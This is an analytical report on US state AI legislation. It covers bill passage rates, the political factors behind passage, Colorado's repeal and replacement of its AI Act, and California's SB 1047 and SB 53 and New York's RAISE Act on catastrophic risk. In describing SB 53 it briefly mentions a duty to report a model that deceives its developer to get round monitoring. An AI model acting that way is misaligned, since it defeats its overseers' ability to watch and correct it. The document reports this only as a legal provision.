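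The other counts are similar or lower. In the University of Florida Public Utility Center's count, at least 15% of bills on transparency and labelling passed, the same minimum as for its five themes combined. In the data from Gluck and colleagues, one of 14 transparency bills became law (7%), as did two of 26 bills on generative AI (8%), a category defined mainly by disclosure. Both rates are below the 11% for all bills in that data that would bind industry. Dawson and colleagues found that two of 31 bills on generative AI transparency had passed by June 2025.

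Watermarking bills passed slightly more often. Fábrega and colleagues found that seven of 43 legislative documents had become law. Excluding the European Union's AI Act, which was one of the seven, and ten bills in Congress, none of which passed, six of 32 state bills became law, or 19%. The researchers searched for terms such as "watermark" and "disclosure", so the set also includes election and deepfake bills. Utah's SB 131, one of the six, applies only to audio and video intended to influence voting. Most of the failed bills died when their legislative session ended.

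These rates are not final, because about 80% of the transparency bills in the Brookings data were still active in October 2025 and many could pass in 2026. But the share still active was also high for bills to protect individuals, so there is no obvious reason to expect transparency bills to gain more from the extra year.

Disclosure duties are nevertheless common in the AI laws that do pass. Gluck and colleagues found that notices to users were the most common safeguard in laws and regulations on particular uses of AI, appearing in eight. Utah's HB 452, for example, requires mental health chatbots to say that they are not human, but it also restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. The frequency of disclosure duties doesn't show that bills pass because disclosure is all they require.

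The passage rates also depend on which version of a bill a researcher classifies. Connecticut's SB 2 began as a general framework for high-risk AI, but the version the state Senate passed dealt mainly with transparency. If it had become law, it would have counted as a high-risk bill under its original text and as a disclosure bill under its final text. It still failed, so reducing a bill to disclosure was not always enough to get it passed.

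### Frontier-risk bills

The Carnegie Endowment describes California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. In 2025, two of the seven bills that Gluck and colleagues labelled as dealing with frontier or foundation models became law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. That is 29%, nearly three times the rate for all the bills in their tracker that would bind industry. Counting SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, the rate is two of eight, or 25%.

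With so few bills, one governor's decision can change the result completely. A veto of the RAISE Act would have cut the 2025 rate from 29% to 14%, and one more law would have raised it to 43%. A *confidence interval* shows how wide a range of underlying chances is compatible with the record. The usual shortcut for calculating one works badly here, giving a range from –5% to 62%, and a negative chance is impossible. The *Wilson interval* is better suited to small samples:

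(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of bills, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 2/7 and n = 7, the formula gives (0.560 ± 0.433) ÷ 1.549, or about 8% to 64%. The same calculation for other kinds of bill shows how much the interval depends on the number of bills.

| Kind of bill | Became law | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
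| Deepfakes, 2025 | 68 of 301 | 23% | 18% to 28% |
| Transparency and trust | about 23 of 148 | 15.5% | 11% to 22% |
| High-risk AI, 2025 | 2 of 28 | 7% | 2% to 23% |
| Chatbots | 4 of 9 | 44% | 19% to 73% |
| Frontier-risk | 2 of 7 | 29% | 8% to 64% |
| Frontier-risk and "AI safety", fewest possible bills | 2 of 13 | 15% | 4% to 42% |
| Frontier-risk and "AI safety", most possible bills | 2 of 18 | 11% | 3% to 33% |

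The interval for frontier-risk bills contains the rates for disclosure bills, deepfake bills and all AI bills. Chance could easily have produced the high pass rate for frontier-risk bills. If the 17 laws in Gluck and colleagues' data had been picked at random from the 160 bills that would bind industry, two or more of them would have been frontier-risk bills about one time in six. Even the wide interval probably understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that each bill passes or fails independently and has the same chance of passing. But bills in different states often borrow from each other, and both frontier-risk bills that passed came from large states with Democratic governors.

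The last two rows of the table account for bills that may aim at catastrophic harm but are not labeled as frontier-model bills. Gluck and colleagues have a separate "AI safety" category of 13 bills that require safety testing, published safety protocols or whistleblower protection. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are in both categories, so the two categories together contain at most 18 different bills, or only 13 if all seven frontier bills are also safety bills. The combined passage rate is therefore between 11% and 15%, roughly the average for AI bills that would bind industry.

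The share of safety bills that became law rises again if the count extends past 2025. Two other safety bills, California's SB 813 and AB 1405, passed at least one chamber in 2025 and carried over. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists both as enacted. Counting them brings the total to four laws from 13 to 18 bills, or 22% to 31%. But both concern outside organisations that assess or audit AI systems in general, so they are only partly about catastrophic risk.

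Whichever definition is used, the record to 2025 does not show that frontier-risk bills pass less often than other AI bills, and it is too thin to show that they pass more often. Disclosure bills do not pass unusually often either, though this depends partly on how SB 53 and the RAISE Act are classified. Both laws require published safety plans, and adding them to Gluck and colleagues' transparency category would raise its passage rate from one of 14 (7%) to three of 16 (19%). Passage rates therefore give little reason to start with a disclosure bill on a milder harm on the grounds that a bill on catastrophic risk could not pass. The case for that order has to rest on how the first law affects the next bill's chances of passing.

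## Why do some AI bills pass while broad ones stall or are undone?

A state AI bill is more likely to pass if its sponsor is politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. This alignment helps explain which bills become law, but not why high-risk AI bills have done so badly, or why Colorado repealed the only broad act of this kind a state had passed. Those bills put duties on organisations in almost every field, and the governors of Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut doubted that the duties were worth their cost.

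### What predicts passage

For a 2025 Georgia Institute of Technology dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim collected the full text of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Kim then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. Bills did significantly better when their sponsor was aligned with both the legislature and the governor. They also did better with more co-sponsors, and in states with more technology jobs and more institutional capacity. They did worse in states with larger economies, more educated populations and a higher Republican share of the presidential vote. Kim suggests that large, educated states have more interest groups to satisfy and stricter procedures.

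The dissertation also found that legislators often reintroduce the same text in the same state in a later session. A bill that fails three years in a row may therefore count as three failures, so the data contain fewer independent cases than bills.

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied an earlier and quieter period. They found 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. States were less likely to adopt an AI law in years when unemployment or inflation was high. States with large economies, and those where Democrats controlled the whole state government, were somewhat more likely to adopt one, but neither result was significant at the usual 5% level. The governor's party made no significant difference by itself. The inflation result is weaker than it looks because the study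 used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. Other national events in those few years could have produced the same pattern.

Parinandi and colleagues looked at how individual legislators voted in 32 final votes on AI bills. On bills to protect consumers, they estimated that a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting yes and a Republican 84%. They found no consistent party difference on other AI bills, most of which promoted economic development. But leaders rarely hold a final vote on a bill they expect to fail, so these votes provide little evidence about the many bills that die in committee.

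Denford and colleagues applied a different method to the 386 bills in the Brookings tracker. Qualitative comparative analysis looks for combinations of conditions that tend to occur with an outcome. The researchers described each state by its income, its success in reducing poverty, its workforce's skills, its business environment, its governor's party and the way its residents usually vote. Four combinations went with bills not passing, listed here from the strongest to the weakest:

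- a weak environment for new businesses;
- a workforce with few advanced skills;
- high incomes and a Democratic-leaning electorate;
- a Democratic governor and a Republican-leaning electorate.

Most of the bills counted as "not passing" were still active in October 2025, so the analysis mixes slow bills with failed ones. This explains why a less skilled workforce was associated both with bills not passing and with bills not failing. Bills in those states tended to sit in committee. The researchers' explanations for each pattern, such as a shortage of local experts to advise legislators, are speculation.

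### Where the studies agree

Both Kim's results and the Brookings analysis suggest that bills struggle when the people who must approve them are politically divided. Parinandi and colleagues' weak result for unified Democratic control is consistent with this. Both also found that a strong local technology or business sector helped bills. This may be because companies, though they lobby against many AI bills, also support some and help redraft others.

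The findings on wealth appear to conflict because the studies measured different outcomes. Denford and colleagues, like Kim, found that richer and better-educated states had higher failure rates, while Parinandi and colleagues found that states with large economies were more likely to adopt AI laws. A state that considers a hundred bills can pass several and still reject most, which is roughly what California did from 2019 to 2024. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a companion study by Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), found that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states introduced the most AI bills, so the states most interested in regulating AI also produce many of the failures.

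### How AI bills became partisan

Parinandi and colleagues found that votes on AI bills were less partisan than other votes in 2019 but more partisan than the average vote by 2022.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* gives the most detailed account of this change. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 legislators' offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and 45% supported making companies assess the risks of certain AI products. Neither figure differed significantly by party. The parties disagreed about how formal the rules should be, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, and none came from California or Texas, so these percentages are rough.

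The study also covers debates over early laws in three states, including Idaho's HB 118 (2019), which dealt with software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The original bill required evidence that the software was free of bias. When other members disputed that there was racial bias to correct, the sponsor, a Republican, shifted the argument to the software's secrecy. Legislators removed the bias requirement, kept public access to the documents behind the software, and passed the bill unanimously.

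In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a bill that made employers notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. A second bill, in 2021, required some of those employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. It also passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it even though it had no enforcement provisions.

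The two Colorado cases suggest that the subject of a bill can matter more than its strictness. A 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, with insurance associations on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican support. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour, and only two witnesses, both from the security technology industry, opposed it.

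Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on notices and consent was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats could accept a notice as a first step towards stronger rules, while Republicans could accept it as a way to approve the use of AI and prevent those rules. The agreement could last only until someone proposed the stronger rules.

### What the studies cannot show about content

None of these studies can show whether a weaker version of a failed bill would have passed. Kim's predictors describe the sponsor, the coalition and the state, and the conditions in the Brookings analysis describe states. Parinandi and colleagues sorted bills by purpose, but used those categories to explain votes, not passage. Jacobson and colleagues read their bills closely, but chose only bills that became law, so they could not observe a dispute that killed a bill.

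A study of how a bill's content affects its chances would have to record the duties in each bill at every stage, then compare bills with similar sponsors in similar states. Even that might mislead, because sponsors weaken the bills they expect to lose, so weakened bills may fail because of the opposition that led to the weakening. Individual cases show which provisions legislators removed and whose objections they were answering, but they can't settle the question either.

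### Colorado's act and its replacement

Colorado's SB 205 had strong political backing when it passed. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, was the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, and Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office. The bill also moved fast: it was introduced on 10 April 2024 and passed its second chamber four weeks later, on 8 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

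The act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system unlawfully treats people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact. People had a right to know that a system was involved in a decision about them and, if the decision went against them, to correct their data and appeal.

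The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the process "rushed" in a letter to Governor Jared Polis (The Colorado Sun, 2024). The Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group, asked him to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed it on 17 May "with reservations". He complained of a "complex compliance regime" in a letter to legislators and urged them to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*.

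CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026) attributes the failure of SB 318, a 2025 bill to revise Colorado's AI Act, to pressure from the technology industry. In a special session that August, legislators passed SB 25B-004, which moved the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. *State Spotlight* also describes SB 25B-004 as a new transparency law, but the final version only changed the date.

In October 2025 Polis set up a work group with members from consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, technology companies and investors. The group unanimously backed a draft replacement, published on 17 March 2026. Rodriguez introduced a version of the draft as SB 189 on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May.

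A lawsuit by the AI company xAI added to the pressure. xAI had asked a federal court to block SB 205, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on its side. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that the court paused enforcement in April. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had joined the request. The work group had already published its draft by then, so the order did not start the rewrite, but it may have made it easier to pass.

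Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) compares Colorado's original AI Act with the law that replaced it. The new law drops most of the internal work the original would have required of companies, but keeps most of the provisions an affected person would notice.

| Provision | SB 205 (2024) | SB 189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
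| Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notices to the attorney general about high-risk systems | Yes | No |
| Notice to the person before use | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of inaccurate personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an unfavourable decision | Yes, where technically feasible | Yes, where commercially reasonable |

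SB 189 also requires developers to give deployers technical documentation, including a system's known limitations and the categories of data used to train it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the office must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, and SB 189 sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer.

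The groups that had fought over SB 205 supported this version. The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026) reports that large technology companies, business associations, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado and a disability rights coalition stood beside Polis as he signed it. Rodriguez called it a bill "nobody's thrilled with but that everyone can live with".

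SB 189 passed in under two weeks, even faster than SB 205, so the speed of the 2024 session was probably not the main problem. The affected groups had negotiated for six months before SB 189 appeared in 2026, while in 2024 many of them felt they had hardly been consulted.

### Virginia, Connecticut, Texas and Utah

Virginia's Democratic-controlled legislature passed HB 2094 in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it. The bill was narrower than Colorado's act in some ways, such as its focus on systems whose output was the principal basis for a decision. In his veto message, Youngkin argued that the bill would discourage investment, that existing laws already dealt with discrimination and privacy, and that the burden would fall hardest on small firms without large legal departments.

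The main opponent of Connecticut's SB 2 was Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat like the bill's sponsor, Senator James Maroney. Lamont worried about Connecticut acting alone and driving companies away. The Senate passed the bill in 2024, but the House did not vote on it after Lamont made clear that he might veto it. When Maroney tried again in 2025, the Senate removed most of the duties to manage risk, kept mainly the disclosure requirements, and passed the bill with votes from both parties. Lamont was still unconvinced, and the bill died in the House again. Connecticut enacted an AI law the following year.

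Texas also had one-party government, under Republicans, and the sponsor weakened his bill before the legislature voted. Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first draft, HB 1709, filed in December 2024, resembled Colorado's act in requiring reasonable care and impact assessments. After business groups and conservative critics of regulation objected, Capriglione replaced it in March 2025 with HB 149, which left out most of the private-sector duties. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 in June.

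The Texas act, HB 149, forbids companies to build or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or violence, or violate constitutional rights. Unequal results alone do not prove that intent. A bank whose lending model unintentionally turns down qualified applicants of one race more often does not break the act's rule on discrimination, though it would have faced duties under the first draft. The act also requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and sets up a programme in which companies can test products under relaxed rules.

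Utah shows that a legislature can also narrow a light disclosure law while keeping most of its basic principle. Its 2024 AI act required people in licensed occupations, such as doctors and accountants, to disclose prominently when a client was dealing with generative AI. Other businesses had to disclose it if a customer asked. In 2025, SB 226 limited the first duty to high-risk conversations, such as those that collect health or financial data or give advice on an important personal decision. Other businesses now had to disclose only if the customer asked clearly and unambiguously. The law also protected businesses whose AI identified itself throughout the conversation. The same Republican legislature passed both laws.

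### Why the broad bills lost ground

Critics of high-risk AI bills mostly complained about the cost of compliance. A rule for chatbots mainly affects the companies that run them, and a rule for frontier models affects a handful of developers, but a rule for consequential decisions affects every organisation that uses software to choose employees, tenants, borrowers or students. In Colorado, even school districts complained about SB 205. Each organisation might face only a moderate cost, but every legislator's district had some of these organisations in it.

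The size of that cost remains uncertain. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that Colorado's Department of Law had published no quantitative estimate of what its draft rules for SB 189 would cost (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Business groups also argued that excessive regulation had contributed heavily to Colorado's loss of 11,000 jobs in 2025. That argument may hold for other rules, but companies had never had to comply with SB 205, so the law could have reduced employment only by making them prepare for it or avoid the state.

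Critics also disputed definitions. High-risk bills use phrases such as "substantial factor" to define which tools they cover, including whether they cover a tool that only ranks job applicants. Companies can avoid the law under a narrow reading by having a person approve each result, while a broad reading would cover routine software. SB 189 replaced "substantial factor" with "materially influence", which CAID considers narrower, and excluded tools such as spell-checkers, basic spreadsheets and antivirus software. Crenshaw still asked the department to narrow its rule on when a system is presumed to have a material influence. In the same proceeding, EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

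The definition of discrimination caused a deeper disagreement. Colorado's 2024 act covered unintentional differences in outcomes, while Texas required intent. That choice determines most of what the law does, because an algorithm can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The parties also divided in the early cases over Illinois's 2021 hiring bill and Colorado's insurance bill, which both dealt with racial discrimination, but Idaho's bill passed unanimously after legislators removed its bias requirement.

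A narrow subject helps a bill mainly because it tends to produce fewer organised opponents, and it doesn't help much when those opponents are strong or the bill needs public money. Colorado has examples of each case. According to CAID, the state's successful AI bills usually dealt with a specific harm, had clear victims and provoked no large industry campaign. In the session that replaced SB 205, legislators also passed a chatbot bill and two bills on AI in health care (LexBlog, 2026). Bills to stop landlords from coordinating rents through software were also narrow, but they failed in 2024 and met a veto in 2025 after the property and software industries opposed them. Three bills on using AI to detect wildfires faced no large industry campaign but died because of their cost to the state.

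Governors were the most consistent obstacle. Youngkin vetoed a bill, Lamont stopped one by threatening a veto, and Polis signed one while asking legislators to change it. Lamont and Polis were Democrats with Democratic legislatures, so party alignment, which generally predicts passage, did not guarantee agreement on these bills. Governors answer for a whole state's economy, and all three worried about losing technology companies to states without such rules. Their doubts also reflected what industry had told them about costs and definitions. There are too few cases to tell how much each factor would have mattered without the others.

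### Were these bills like the EU AI Act?

Opponents often described the high-risk bills as American copies of the EU AI Act, and CAID, which is not an opponent, also notes that Colorado's 2024 act drew on similar frameworks. Supporters replied that the comparison greatly overstated the bills' reach. The European law bans some uses of AI, requires a formal assessment of many high-risk systems before sale, and covers policing, border control and critical infrastructure as well as general-purpose models. Its fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Colorado's act dealt with discrimination in decisions about individuals, required no approval before sale, and left enforcement to the attorney general.

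The supporters were right about the range of subjects and the severity of the penalties. The bills borrowed European terms such as "high-risk" and "deployer", which made them look more like the EU act than they were. But the supporters didn't answer the complaint about ordinary businesses. The EU act places most of its high-risk duties on the companies that supply a system, and requires only public bodies and some private users, such as banks that score borrowers, to assess its effect on people's rights. Colorado would have required deployers in many more private industries to do impact assessments, though it exempted some with fewer than 50 employees. For an employer that buys software to screen applicants, the Colorado act could have meant more paperwork than the European one.

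### Passing and lasting

A bill needs a majority and a signature only once to pass, but to last it must also survive later sessions, the courts and the writing of detailed rules. The research on which bills pass does not measure whether they last. A tracker counts both SB 205's passage in 2024 and its repeal in 2026 as successes, although the repeal undid much of the original law.

Colorado's act was unusually vulnerable during the nearly two years between its passage and its start date. The governor publicly wanted it changed. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the state never implemented the act, so no rejected job applicant had used it to get an explanation or an appeal. Supporters therefore had no beneficiaries to cite, while companies were already preparing for the costs that opponents described. This is one form of *self-undermining feedback*, in which a law creates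 the opposition that weakens it.

Even after the repeal, Colorado residents will have more rights than they had before 2024. From 1 January 2027, they will have a right to notice, an explanation, correction of their data and, within limits, human review. As Zweifel-Keegan notes, the new law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. SB 205 may have helped the new law pass. If the work group had not agreed, SB 205's stricter duties would still have been due to start on 30 June 2026, which gave technology companies a reason to compromise with consumer groups. Companies in Connecticut faced no such deadline in 2025, and even the weakened bill died there.

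## How did bills on catastrophic risk become law?

Like the high-risk AI bills, bills on catastrophic risk met more resistance from governors than from legislators. The legislatures of California and New York passed three such bills in 2024 and 2025. Two of them, California's SB 1047 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to rewrite it without the ban. The third bill, California's SB 53, contained no such ban, and Newsom signed it.

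### SB 1047

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to carry out a full shutdown, and publish a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. A full shutdown meant halting the training run and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

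Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable a *critical harm*, and keep records so others could repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from January 2026, two years earlier than in the version an Assembly committee considered in June 2024. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's yearly rules on audits and the computing threshold.

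For a first violation, a court could impose a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations up to 30%. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the maximum would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. These fines applied only if the violation caused injury, damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could also ask a court for damages or an injunction.

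The outside groups that promoted SB 1047, called sponsors in California, included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of the bill with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of dangers as severe as human extinction. Much of the technology industry opposed the bill, as the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) indicates. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* reports that several federal politicians from California, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, shared the industry's worries about innovation, and that this hurt the bill's prospects.

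The Assembly nevertheless passed the bill 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He objected to the bill's criteria for which models to cover, and said that it did not account for how people would use them and was not based on evidence.

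### The governor's expert group

Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the state's supreme court. The group released a draft in March 2025 and its final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. It endorsed no particular bill, as Senator Scott Wiener's office acknowledges in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

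The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the report at length in its analysis of SB 53. The experts advised legislators to focus on *marginal risk*, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. They argued for transparency partly by citing the history of tobacco companies, which knew more about the dangers of their product than the public did. AI developers likewise know the most about what their models can do.

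The experts also recommended an incident reporting system, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They noted that a company might not break any law by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, so a statute that protects only whistleblowers who report illegal conduct would not protect someone who reported such a release. They favoured independent evaluation of safety practices and warned against using company size to decide which developers to regulate, because small firms, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models.

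### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

SB 53 adopted the report's proposals on published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. It departed from the report by setting a threshold based on company revenue and by not requiring independent audits, which the September amendments removed. Those amendments also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the act does not protect an outside tester who finds a danger.

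The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a plan and follow it. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its plan, publishes nothing, fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement about its risks. But the act sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company that publishes a weak one and follows it has complied. Smaller companies that train frontier models must publish a short report and disclose incidents, but the act names no civil penalty if they fail to.

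SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Suppose hackers steal a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. SB 1047 would have given the developer 72 hours to report the theft if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, whereas SB 53 counts the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. But SB 53 also names an event that SB 1047 did not. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

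SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

Some positions changed with the text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly committee reprinted, the company contrasted the bill's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic noted that it and other leading developers already published such plans, but argued that without a legal duty they might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Labour unions, the University of California and dozens of safety and consumer groups also supported the bill.

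The trade associations conceded less. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association welcomed the amendments but said they would still oppose the bill unless Wiener changed it further. They wanted at least 60 days to fix violations, and called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright.

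SB 1047 had passed both chambers and lacked only the governor's agreement. Support in the Assembly rose from 75% of votes cast on SB 1047 to 89% on SB 53. In the Senate it barely changed, from 77% to 78% in the final vote that LegiScan records, so removing the audits, the shutdown duty and the release ban won few extra votes there.

### Did SB 53 answer the veto message?

Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and exempts even more developers from its main duties. The trade associations raised the same objection to SB 53, quoting the governor's experts on DeepSeek. The act puts only light duties on smaller frontier developers and leaves the rest to later legislation.

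He also objected that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data. SB 53 also applies regardless of how customers use the model. Its duties depend on the model's training and the company's revenue, but they are easier to defend because they are no longer stringent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the objection in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that the rules have to apply when a company builds a model, because nobody can enforce limits on what users do with it afterwards.

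SB 1047 was arguably more adaptable than SB 53. A state agency could have changed SB 1047's computing threshold every year, with the board's approval, while only the legislature can change SB 53's. Newsom had a point about cost, though. The agency could not have lowered the $100 million minimum, so the act would not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. SB 53 is more flexible in another way, since developers can revise their safety plans as the technology changes.

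SB 53 addressed Newsom's complaint about evidence. In his veto message, he asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and the expert group supplied a report on the subject. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he called the report "a roadmap". The group's leaders were more guarded, writing in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the act "moves us towards" the principle of trust but verify. Without audits, verification depends mostly on whistleblowers and on the attorney general's willingness to sue.

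In his veto message, the governor also demanded severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors. SB 53's maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just large enough to fall under the law's main duties. But SB 53's fines are easier to impose than SB 1047's would have been, because the state does not have to show harm or imminent danger.

SB 53 removed one of Newsom's stated objections to the bill he had vetoed, but most of the others still applied. His veto message is therefore a poor guide to what he would sign. The two bills differ most in how much they demanded of developers, which he criticised only in passing in the message.

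### New York's RAISE Act

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes compared AI without a safety plan to a car without seatbelts or airbags. The version that both chambers passed in June 2025, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), took much of its structure from SB 1047. It required developers to publish a safety protocol, keep records that would let others repeat their tests, and report incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce this.

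The RAISE Act left out SB 1047's audits, shutdown duty and board. It added coverage of smaller models that a company makes by *distillation* (training them on a larger model's output) if the computing cost more than $5 million. The California committee's analysis of SB 53 says the RAISE Act protects whistleblowers, but it cites an earlier version of the bill. The version that passed has no whistleblower section.

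Hochul had until the end of the year to decide. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a clash between technology industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Bores and Hochul settled on a *chapter amendment*, a common arrangement in New York in which the governor signs a bill and legislative leaders promise to pass a second one that changes it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Hochul recorded this condition in a memo when she signed.

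Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, around 19 March. New York's ban on unsafe releases therefore appears to have been in force for about eight days before the amendment removed it.

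The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the 2025 text and copies most of SB 53, including its definitions, some of its legislative findings and its rule that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. It keeps the original's 72-hour deadline but drops the ban and most of the fines. Unlike both SB 53 and the original RAISE Act, it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law, paid for by the largest developers. The office can write rules, including additional reporting requirements, and from 2028 it must publish a yearly report with any changes to the law that it recommends.

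### The four texts compared

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table gives each bill's main duties in its final text.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed by the legislature (2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and of some fine-tuned versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and of some distilled versions | As SB 53, except universities doing research |
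| Safety plan | Published; must meet a duty of reasonable care | Published; the developer sets the standard and must follow it | Published; must appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm | As SB 53, but "in detail" |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None | None | None |
| Audit | Yearly, by an outside auditor, from 2026 | None | None | None |
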